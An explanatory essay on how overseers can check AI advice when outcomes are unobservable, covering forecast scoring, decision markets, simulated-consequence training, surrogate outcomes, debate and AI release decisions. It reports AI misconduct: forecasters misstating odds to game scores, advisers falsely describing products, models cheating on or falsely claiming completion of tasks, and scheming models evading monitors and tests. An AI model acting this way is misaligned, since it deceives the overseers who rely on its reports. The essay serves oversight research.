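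An AI's real reasons for its advice don't always matter. If it recommends a treatment and gives as its reason that 49% of similar patients recover with it and 21% without it, a reviewer can check both figures and confirm that the recommendation follows. The advice is then sound however the AI reached it. The real reasons matter when the stated ones leave something out, or when the overseer wants to predict what the AI will advise in the next case.

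An overseer can look for hidden reasons by rerunning the AI with one detail of the file changed, as the researchers did with nationality. If a bank changed only the nationality on 200 applications and no decision changed, it could be about 95% confident that nationality alone changes fewer than 1.5% of decisions on applications like these. The bank would have to repeat each run a few times if the AI's answers vary by chance.

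The method finds only the influences someone thinks to test. A bank that changes only the nationality on applications won't discover that the AI's advice also depends on applicants' first names. The method also can't show whether an influence is a mistake. If a hospital finds that an AI's advice depends on a blood test its explanation never mentioned, the AI may be relying on a quirk of the training data or on something real about the disease that reviewers don't yet understand.

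## Can a forecast, a simulation or an early sign replace the outcome nobody sees?

When a trial is impossible and the records can't settle the question, an overseer can look for a substitute for the missing outcome. The overseer could ask for a forecast of each option's result, simulate the options, or use an early measurement instead of waiting years for the result that matters.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

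A conditional forecast is a forecast of what will happen if someone takes a particular option. Suppose a hospital must choose between options A and B, and asks an AI how likely each is to succeed. The AI's best estimates are 60% for A and 5% for B. The hospital takes the option with the higher forecast and scores the AI by its squared error on that option, because it never sees how the other would have turned out. An AI that honestly reports a probability p has an expected loss of p(1 − p):

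if the hospital takes A: 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24

if the hospital takes B: 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475

B almost always fails, so its outcome is easy to forecast and the AI scores better if the hospital chooses it. The AI can steer the hospital to B by forecasting only a 4% chance of success for A. B then usually fails, and nobody learns that A would probably have succeeded. Over 100 such decisions, the honest AI leads to about 60 successes and a total loss of 24, while the dishonest one leads to about 5 successes and a total loss of 4.75. An overseer who compared the two records would conclude that the dishonest AI was five times as accurate.

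A developer who trained an AI on this score, or kept the best-scoring of several AIs, would favour AIs that describe good options as worse than they are, even without intending to.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if forecasts alone determine which option the decision maker takes, no scoring method can guarantee that an honest forecast has a better expected score than any other. Chen, Kash and colleagues showed in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014) that such a guarantee requires every option to have some chance of being chosen, however bad its forecast. This requirement has no exceptions in a market with many forecasters, and the exceptions for a single forecaster are too rare to be useful.

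The proof uses two forecasters who agree about B but disagree about A, which one thinks would succeed 60% of the time and the other 90%. If the hospital will never take A, no result can favour one forecaster over the other, so the same report gives both the best expected score. Because they disagree about A, that report can't be honest for both.

Giving every option a chance isn't enough by itself. Chen and colleagues also use inverse-probability weighting, dividing each score by the option's chance of being taken. The table shows the AI's expected loss under three methods:

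| How the hospital chooses and scores | AI is honest | AI gives A a 4% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| always takes the option with the higher forecast | 0.240 | 0.048 |
| takes it 90% of the time and the other option 10% | 0.221 | 0.098 |
| the same, with each score divided by the option's chance | 0.288 | 0.601 |

Only the third method makes lying a bad strategy. Chen and colleagues compare it to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students neglect questions they know will never be marked. But if any question might be marked, and those less likely to be marked carry extra weight, students do best by preparing for all of them.

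Under this method, the hospital in the example would take the 5% option a tenth of the time, which would lower its success rate from 60% to 54.5%. It could reduce the chance of taking that option to 1%, but then each error on that option would count 100 times over. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that such small chances make the forecaster's reward highly variable and expose whoever pays it to large losses. No doctor could ethically give a patient a treatment that everyone expects to fail just to give a forecaster a reason to be honest.

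Even if the overseer could score every forecast, an AI with a stake in the decision might distort its answers. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) analyses AI agents whose stated confidence affects how much they may do without approval. Scoring such an agent on accuracy rewards it for stating its true confidence, but if it also earns rewards for tasks that need approval, it has a reason to state whatever confidence gets those tasks approved.

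### Paying for the recommendation alone

An overseer can avoid the problem by not asking for forecasts of the rejected options. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies an expert who recommends one option, which the decision maker always takes. If the expert owns a share in the result, it gains most by recommending the option with the highest expected value.

If the decision maker sells the shares at rising prices, the expert's purchases can also reveal how likely it thinks the recommended option is to succeed. Suppose each share pays $1 if the chosen option succeeds, and the first share costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents, and so on. An expert that recommends A and thinks A has a 60% chance of success will buy 60 shares, since the 61st would cost more than it is worth. The expert pays $18.30 for them and expects to receive $36, for a profit of $17.70. If it recommended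 B, which it thinks has a 5% chance, it would buy 5 shares and expect a profit of 10 cents. It therefore recommends A, and the overseer can infer the 60% estimate from the number of shares bought.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the decision maker can strictly reward honesty about the expected value of the recommended option, but not about anything else that might happen under it. If a hospital paid extra for accurate forecasts of side effects, for example, the adviser would have a reason to recommend treatments with predictable side effects over better ones.

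The same limit generally applies when there are several experts, so none of them should be able to benefit from failure. This rules out having a second AI look for faults in the first AI's advice and rewarding it when that advice goes badly. If its criticism could influence the choice, the second AI would gain by steering the hospital towards an option that will fail.

Giving an AI adviser a share in the result is a form of outcome supervision. It gives the AI a good reason to recommend A, if the measured result includes everything the hospital cares about and the AI can't tamper with the measurement. But it doesn't let an overseer check the recommendation. An overseer who suspects that B was better has only the AI's word and one result, which depends partly on luck.

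### Do decision markets measure causes?

Conditional forecasts can also come from many people betting against each other. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders bet on what will happen under each option and get their money back if that option isn't taken. Hanson calls government by such markets futarchy.

Refunds create the same incentive to lie as before. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever has the higher chance of profit according to the market. Market prices currently put the chance at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only 1/3. If he corrects only the solar price, the company chooses wind, the solar bets are refunded and he earns nothing. If he also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment,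 and pays him for correcting the solar price.

Even if every price were an honest forecast, another problem would remain, and it became the subject of a dispute in 2025. The blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that a conditional price measures what tends to happen when people take an option, which can differ from what the option causes. Forecasts can therefore be confounded, just as records can. Suppose traders think Tesla would do slightly better without Elon Musk as chief executive, but have heard rumours that the chair of the board hates him and might wreck the company to hurt him. If she fired him, the rumours would probably be true, so Tesla's price conditional on the firing would be low even though the firing itself would help.

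Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (2026) compares movements in two betting prices and infers that one candidate was lowering the Democrats' chance of winning by about 10 percentage points, relative to an unknown replacement. As the post acknowledges, this assumes that the news behind those movements affected the party's prospects only by changing the candidate's chance of dropping out.

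Dynomight argues that the problem remains even if the market makes the decision. Suppose the market will choose which of two coins to flip, and a contract on the chosen coin pays $1 for heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. If traders expect to learn which kind of coin B is before the market closes, a contract on B is worth nearly $1. They collect the dollar if B always lands heads, and get a refund if it always lands tails because the market will then choose A. A contract on A is worth only 60 cents, although A is the better choice for anyone who has to decide now.

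Someone ran this as a real market, and traders did bid B far above A. Hanson accepts the result in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* but blames it on a sequence in which traders set the prices, new information arrives, and only then does someone decide. His remedy is to decide as soon as the prices are set and to let anyone with inside information trade. If the decision date is uncertain, the organisers can run a new market before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he adds that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the prices don't contain, and suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals the market accepts.

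*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* replies that a market can create the problem by itself. Its example is a proposal to build an enormous bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The bull would waste money, but traders might believe the market approves such projects only when the economy is strong.

With some invented numbers, suppose that a strong economy and a weak one are equally likely, that they score 100 and 60 on a scale of national welfare, and that the bull costs 2 points. If the market approves the bull 90% of the time when the economy is strong and 10% of the time when it is weak, then:

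average welfare if approved = 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 − 2 = 94

average welfare if rejected = 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 60 = 64

The bull seems to add 30 points but actually subtracts 2. If a coin flip replaced the market's decision in 5% of cases, the apparent benefit would fall only to 28.4. The market would give the right answer of −2 only if traders bet solely on the cases decided by coin flip. But then a company that wants a contract could push up the price of its own proposal with little risk, because its bets would almost always be refunded. Multiplying the payouts, as Chen and colleagues do, would make such manipulation riskier, but everyone would have to stake much more.

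The two sides partly disagree about what traders know at the last moment. If the price just before the decision reflects everything they know about the economy, they learn nothing new from the market's verdict, and Hanson's remedy works. If each trader still expects to learn something from the verdict, the bias remains. There is little evidence from real organisations. In the mid-2000s, Ford ran markets on whether customers would like certain car features, conditional on Ford testing them. The low and middling prices turned out to be much too high. Traders may have assumed that any feature worth testing was promising, but Ford may also have cancelled some bets, which would distort the comparison.

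An overseer can run into the same confusion with a single AI. If the overseer asks how many people will fall ill if the government closes the schools, the AI might give a higher number than if they stay open, because governments tend to close schools when an epidemic is severe. The overseer should instead ask about the same epidemic with the schools open and with them closed. That makes the question causal, but the answer is no easier to check.

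### Showing raters simulated consequences

A simulator can try both options on the same patient from the same starting point, which no hospital can do. The results are about a simulated patient, so they are only as reliable as the simulator. Simulation can still help with the narrower problem that an adviser may mislead the people who rate its advice.

Developers often train language models on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person who rates advice straight away has to guess how it will turn out, and the AI can influence that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing raters the likely consequences first. The AI talks to a user, the user makes a decision, and a second model simulates what follows before the rater gives a score.

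The experiments tested this with AI advisers for shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each scenario, the adviser saw a table listing the price and eight features of three options, such as a television's resolution. The user couldn't see the features and had to ask about them. A larger language model played the users and the raters, and simulated the consequences.

The researchers measured how much the advice really helped on a scale from −1 to 1. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,500 when $1,000 would have been enough scored 0.67. For one shopping adviser, built on Llama-2-7B, the results were:

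| How the adviser was trained | Average rating (−1 to 1) | Real benefit (−1 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| on immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| on ratings after consequences simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| on ratings after consequences simulated by the adviser's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The adviser trained on immediate ratings received almost perfect scores, while at least 71% of its simulated customers bought something that lacked what they needed. In one conversation it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The adviser that Liang and colleagues trained with simulated consequences said that none of the options had 8K resolution. Training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered the real benefit when the advice was about restaurants or courses.

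Liang and colleagues then tested two shopping advisers, built on a newer model, with 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated consequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before learning the facts (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the facts (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People couldn't tell the two advisers apart until they learned whether their purchase met the requirement. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can fail to reveal bad advice. But the setting was artificial, because participants chose from fixed questions, received prepared answers and didn't spend their own money.

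Showing raters a simulated result makes sense when the result doesn't depend on luck, even though the earlier advice was to collect ratings before raters know the result, and MONA relies on approval by foresight. A customer who finds out that a television doesn't have 8K resolution has caught the adviser in a false statement. But a simulated death after a bypass operation could be part of the 8% death rate that everyone expected, and showing it to raters would invite outcome bias. For medical advice, it would be better to show raters what happened to 100 simulated patients under each option.

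### When the simulator makes the same mistakes

Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator doesn't have to be accurate to remove the incentive to mislead. The adviser can't change the simulated consequences by describing a product more favourably, as long as the simulator doesn't use that description. The approach still worked when the adviser's own model ran the simulation, though the advice was slightly less useful.

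Showing raters simulated outcomes protects against an adviser that misleads people about facts it has, but not against one that has the facts wrong. Suppose 21% of patients recover without a treatment and only 15% recover with it, but an AI assumes that 49% recover with it. A simulator built on the same assumption would show about 49 recoveries for every 100 treated patients, and raters would reward the AI for recommending a harmful treatment. Running the simulation 10,000 times would only estimate the mistaken 49% more precisely. In the shopping task, a table of features settled whether a purchase was suitable, but no such table exists for whether a patient will recover.

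Using a different model as the simulator helps only if it makes different mistakes, and models that learned from the same medical literature may share its errors. The better test is to have the simulator predict the results of real trials that aren't in its training data. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments with American participants. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.85, and it was about as high for experiments that hadn't been published when the model was trained. If the effects follow bell curves, a correlation of r means that the model would correctly rank two randomly chosen options this often:

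chance of picking the better option = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For r = 0.85, this is 82%. GPT-4 is old, and newer models may do better. But these experiments mostly measured what people said shortly after reading something. A model trained on human writing has far more relevant training data for predicting that than for predicting whether a new drug will prevent deaths in five years' time.

Matching the results of past trials also wouldn't show that a simulator is right about individual patients. Two simulators could both match the recovery rates in the running example and still give different answers about whether the treatment harms anyone, and we couldn't tell from the trial which was right.

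### Early signs

Doctors and regulators often can't wait for the outcome they care about, so they use a surrogate outcome, an earlier measurement that stands in for it. Blood pressure is one of the better surrogates, because several kinds of drug have reduced both blood pressure and strokes in trials. A reviewer's grade for a piece of advice is also a surrogate.

It isn't enough for the early sign to predict the outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a much stricter condition, which is that once we know the early sign, knowing which option the patient received tells us nothing more about the outcome:

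P(outcome | early sign, option) = P(outcome | early sign)

An invented example shows how a surrogate can fail this test. Suppose 10% of heart patients with frequent irregular heartbeats die within a year, compared with 4% of other heart patients. A drug cuts the share with frequent irregular beats from 80% to 20%, but it also has a toxic effect that kills another 5% of everyone who takes it:

| | Patients with frequent irregular beats | Deaths predicted from the heartbeats | Actual deaths |
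| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the drug | 80 in 100 | 8.8 in 100 | 8.8 in 100 |
| With the drug | 20 in 100 | 5.2 in 100 | 10.2 in 100 |

Here the drug affects survival in a way that the early sign doesn't reflect. An early sign can also mislead because it is only a symptom. If a damaged heart causes both the irregular beats and the deaths, suppressing the beats may not improve survival.

Averages can mislead even when the early sign affects survival. Suppose a drug stops irregular heartbeats in 70 of 100 patients, lowering their risk of death by 1 percentage point each, and starts them in 10 others, raising their risk by 20 points each. Far more patients improve on the early sign than get worse, but the drug causes a net 1.3 extra deaths per 100 patients.

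The best-known failure of a surrogate, an early sign used in place of the outcome, involved drugs that suppress extra, irregular heartbeats. Heart attack survivors with these beats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs clearly reduced the beats, so many doctors prescribed them in the 1980s. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also saved lives. It randomised only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, so the early sign had improved in every one of them.

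In 1989, the researchers stopped the trial early for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%). Heart rhythm problems, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on the placebo.

An AI that learned from heart rhythm recordings would have recommended these drugs, and an overseer who checked its advice against later recordings would have concluded that the advice worked. As with reviewers' grades, training could make such failures more likely, because an AI rewarded for improving an early sign may find options that improve the sign without helping the patient survive.

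To test a surrogate, researchers need to check across several trials whether the options that improved the early sign also improved the final outcome. A link that holds for one kind of drug may not hold for the next, so when an AI recommends something new, someone still needs to count the later outcomes, with a comparison group. Doctors' own experience is a poor replacement for this comparison. At the rates in CAST, a doctor with 20 such patients would expect 1.7 deaths in ten months with the drugs and 0.7 without them, a difference of one death.

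## What is left when the decision is unique and the adviser knows more than the overseer?

Suppose an AI company has to decide whether to release a model more capable than any before it. AI agents designed and ran most of the safety tests, and their report recommends release. The company's leaders can't check everything in the report, so they have to decide how far to trust it.

Companies are getting close to this situation. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that people still make the release decisions at leading AI companies, but AI systems do most of the reviewing. On Anthropic's main internal platform, AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two records in a thousand, so people read at most about one in a million.

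A trial can't settle the question, because the company can't both release this model and hold it back. Its past releases were of weaker models. Suppose the agents had recommended ten earlier releases and none had led to a disaster. Even if every release carried the same risk, that record would be consistent with a disaster rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

Results may also come too late. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it), it can't take them back. A year without a disaster would be weak evidence that the advice was good, because a disaster might well have been unlikely even if the advice was poor.

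The leaders could examine the agents' reasoning instead, but only the parts they have the time and knowledge to follow. They could ask for a simulation of the release, but it might contain the same mistakes as the agents' reasoning.

### Why AI errors may be harder to catch

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that such advice could be badly wrong even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. They examine a plan in which AI agents gradually take over research on making AI safe. At each stage, the agents help estimate the chance that the next model is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the chance looks low enough, the company puts the new model to work, which then helps assess its successor.

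Making this estimate involves tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One is deciding what a safety test shows. Researchers can't safely give a model the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and then have to judge how much these reveal.

Another such task is combining pieces of evidence that could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming. Ten research papers then report reassuring results, each of which was certain if the model is not scheming and 50% likely if it is. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on one theory of how AI models behave, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false the results would be reassuring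 either way. Then:

chance of ten reassuring results if the model is scheming = 0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1 = 0.101

chance that the model is scheming = 0.101 ÷ (0.101 + 1) = 9%

The risk is 9%, about 90 times what the reviewer thought, even though none of the papers contains a mistake. Another thousand papers that relied on the same theory would not change it.

Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers may find them harder to catch in AI research. The best-supported reason is that training on people's approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues observed this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), when they trained a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding it for convincing a weaker AI judge. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct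 answers fell.

AI agents can also produce more work than anyone can read. When OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, they generated 130 billion tokens of text. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read it. Nobody had to read it all because a computer program verified the result, but no such program can check whether a set of safety tests justifies a release.

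There is less evidence for the other three reasons. Agents with the same weights and training data may repeat one another's mistakes, though human researchers share assumptions too. AI errors may also look unfamiliar. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. That error is easy to prevent once someone has thought of it. Finally, nobody knows yet whether research on superhuman AI will depend on arguments that no human can follow.

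The most important step in Bowkis and colleagues' argument is that a company that wrongly concludes that its model is safe may discover the mistake only through a catastrophe. By contrast, experiments and a better theory forced physicists to give up the aether, an invisible substance that many in the 19th century believed light travels through. A reader's comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* on the online forum LessWrong makes the related point that research to make AI more capable has objective measures of success, such as revenue, and that researchers doing it can recover from a failure and try again.

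This step is weaker for today's models, whose failures are often visible and harmless. According to Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. Developers found both problems by testing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that much safety research is ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating, and he worries more about the research that isn't.

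The argument is therefore strongest for the first model that could both cause a catastrophe and hide its intentions. Even in that case, it doesn't show that a company would do better without AI agents as researchers, because they might find dangers that people would miss.

### Splitting the advice into claims that people can check

An overseer who can't judge a long argument may still be able to judge parts of it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when this is enough. In their method, a person picks one detail at a time to check, rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it after enough checks have passed. They prove that the chance of accepting a false claim stays below a chosen limit, however cleverly the AI answers. This guarantee requires the person to know how likely each check is to expose a false claim and how often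 they make mistakes when checking.

Suppose the case for releasing a model consists of 1,000 factual statements, and a reviewer checks 29 of them at random. For simplicity, assume that the reviewer always recognises a false statement but wrongly rejects a true one 1% of the time:

| False statements among the 1,000 | Chance that the case passes |
| --- | --- |
| none | 75% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 100 | about 3% |

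The reviewer would almost always reject a case with 100 false statements, but would hardly ever reject a case with only one. More checks would catch more errors, but would also cause the reviewer to reject more sound cases. So random checks work well when errors are common, but badly when one false statement can make the release a disaster.

Different experts can also check different parts. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use specialists who can't identify the right answer but can rule out an answer in their own field. A cardiologist might be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what is wrong. If each question has K possible answers and chance decides which specialist to ask, then for the questions where the specialist rules out an answer:

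accuracy = (K − 1) × share of questions where the AI avoids the ruled-out answer − (K − 2)

With four possible answers, an AI that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time is right 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70% of the time. The overseer can estimate this accuracy without knowing any of the right answers, but needs nearly four times as many questions to be as precise as an overseer who knows them. The method measures an adviser's accuracy over many questions, so it can't show whether the advice on one release is right.

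The main objection to splitting advice into parts is that some parts still require judgement. A reviewer can confirm that an agent ran an experiment as described, but may not be able to judge reliably how relevant the experiment is to a new model. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdicts were unreliable. Recombining the parts is also difficult. A reviewer who correctly approved each of the ten papers in the earlier example could still conclude that the risk was 0.1% when it was 9%.

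### Having AIs argue in front of a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and others proposed having two AIs argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent was looking for flaws.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and each had one true and one false answer. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. The table shows how often judges chose the true answer:

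| Judge and format | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person, two AIs debating | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, one AI arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Several people voting, two AIs debating | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, two AIs debating | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, two AIs debating | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate helped people and a single adviser didn't, which is encouraging because most AI advice comes from a single adviser. But 57.6% accuracy is still low, since tossing a coin would give the right answer half the time. If the company's leaders thought release and delay equally likely to be right, such a judge's verdict should raise their confidence in the option the judge favored only to about 58%. Results for AI judges were mixed, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline wasn't statistically significant. When Carro and colleagues asked people about a related question instead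 of the one debated, the improvement was smaller and also not significant.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps. One AI solved a programming or logic problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker AI judged the solution. In three of five combinations of models, the critic helped, and the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked less itself once it had the critic's opinion. A single critique provided most of the benefit, so the overseer may not need a full debate.

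Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Engels and others, which compared four contests between a weaker overseer and a stronger AI. Overseers succeeded most often in debate, but they succeeded less often in all four contests as the AI grew stronger.

Debate can also make training safer. Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics experiment and rewarded it for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge stayed accurate for much longer. At its best, the model answered 74.7% of problems correctly, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when trained on the right answers. But in early runs the critic learned to win nearly every time by writing at length, so the researchers had to limit it to 150 words or fewer. They expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

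People are vulnerable to such tactics too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a misleading early emphasis, which moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. The study used only debates in which the tactic had swayed at least one AI judge, so a random tactic might work less well, but an AI trained to win would also keep the tactics that work.

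In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the AIs instead cooperate to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify. This improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average. For the release decision, this method might show that two AIs disagree only about whether the model recognised a particular test, which engineers could investigate. But if the AIs share a mistaken assumption, they won't disagree about it, so neither format would bring it to the judge's attention.

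### Training on tasks that people can check

Developers could train an adviser on problems with known answers and hope that the skill carries over to problems without them. Some of the best evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In that study, AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The agents could see their scores on several tests of each behaviour, but didn't know about one further test the researchers had held back.

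For all ten behaviours, the agents' best method also improved the score on the hidden test. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven behaviours for which the researchers had proposed ideas. However, the researchers had no chance to revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods per behaviour. When the agents worked with only one test, the improvement didn't carry over.

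Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument and accept its main distinction. They chose problems whose solutions tests can measure, so that human judgement doesn't decide whether a solution works. Even so, agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs, for instance by resubmitting the same method to try for a luckier score. The researchers detected and excluded these runs.

But this experiment showed only that the small models' improved behaviour carried over from some tests to another test that the researchers could score. It didn't show whether the agents' skill as researchers would carry over to a judgement such as "these tests are enough to justify a release". Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the AI could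 predict their results perfectly and still design bad tests, and nobody would have a reliable way to find out.

### Taking small steps that can be reversed

The company could also replace the one big decision with smaller ones, releasing the model to a few customers first and expanding only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the model has a flaw that causes one serious incident in every 100,000 uses. If 1,000 customers each use it ten times a day for a month, there is a 95% chance of at least one incident, and the expected number is three. Releasing it to a million such customers straight away would cause about 3,000 incidents in the same month.

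Small steps also make some of the missing comparisons possible. If the company chose the early customers at random, it could compare them with those still waiting. The plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine also uses small steps, with each model assessing a successor only slightly more capable than itself.

A step is reversible only if someone can stop the model before it does lasting damage. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person started reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Stopping also costs money. Anthropic reports that sessions with its Claude models spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, so a company under competitive pressure has a reason to shorten its reviews.

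The more serious objection is that a small step may reveal nothing about a danger that appears only after a large one. A scheming model might behave well with 1,000 customers and badly once it controls something important. Pistillo and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones trained to misbehave.

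Small chances of error can also add up. If each assessment has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that 20 in a row are correct is 82%. The true figure could be lower, because a scheming model that passes one assessment could help falsify the next.

### From many short decisions to one long one

An AI with an excellent record on short tasks can still give bad advice on a long one. If it gets 99.9% of steps right and a conclusion depends on 1,000 steps, it will get all of them right only 37% of the time, unless it notices and corrects its mistakes. Short tasks with clear answers also don't test whether the AI can judge which evidence matters.

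Long tasks are also harder to supervise. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models as monitors of programming work. In one test, the monitors had to find important choices that the instructions had left open. The best scored 0.49 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed choices and false alarms, and 0.56 when the researchers organised the evidence for it. Another test included changes that the existing software checks didn't catch, such as giving credit for answers that were similar, but not identical, to the right one. An agent that made such a change to a safety test could alter the test's conclusion without anyone noticing.

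More short tasks won't resolve this uncertainty. Suppose an AI is right on 99% of short decisions, and an overseer thinks there is a 70% chance that it will be equally good at long ones. If not, it will be right 60% of the time (all these figures are invented). Then:

chance that its advice on a long decision is right = 0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 60% = 87%

A perfect record on short decisions would raise this only to 88%. Becoming 90% confident that the skill carries over would raise it to 95%.

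The overseer could become more confident by testing the AI on long decisions whose answers someone else already knows. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that finished after the AI's training data ends. The AI would get the early notes and continue the project, and the overseer could compare its conclusions with what the researchers eventually found. If the AI did equally well on projects that lasted a week, a month and a year, that would be better evidence of how it would do on a two-year project than any number of one-hour tasks. The evidence would be stronger still if the projects covered different subjects, so that one shared assumption couldn't explain all the successes.

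The overseer should also test the people who approve the advice. Pistillo and colleagues propose giving them deliberately flawed recommendations and counting how many they reject. US airport security does something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. If a company's reviewers caught 45 of 50 planted flaws, their true detection rate for such flaws would probably be between 78% and 97%. The rate might be lower for real advice, because people are more careful when they suspect a test and because real advice may contain flaws that nobody thought to plant. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of this kind on the people who review AI agents' work at these companies.

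The need for such evidence was part of a public dispute in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think people should, in many cases, hand authority to superintelligent AI once that is safe. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying people should drive far less once statistics show that the cars are safer. Such statistics are possible because cars make millions of similar trips, anyone can count the accidents, and human drivers on the same roads provide a comparison. Decisions such as whether to release a powerful new model don't produce comparable statistics.

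Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both argued for keeping people in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports him as saying that AI should remain subject to democratic processes and that society should never give up self-determination for the sake of efficiency or security. Mills quotes him as saying earlier that in many cases people will want to stay in charge, even if they make worse decisions. In those cases, proof that an AI gives better advice would be a reason to listen to it, but not to let it decide.
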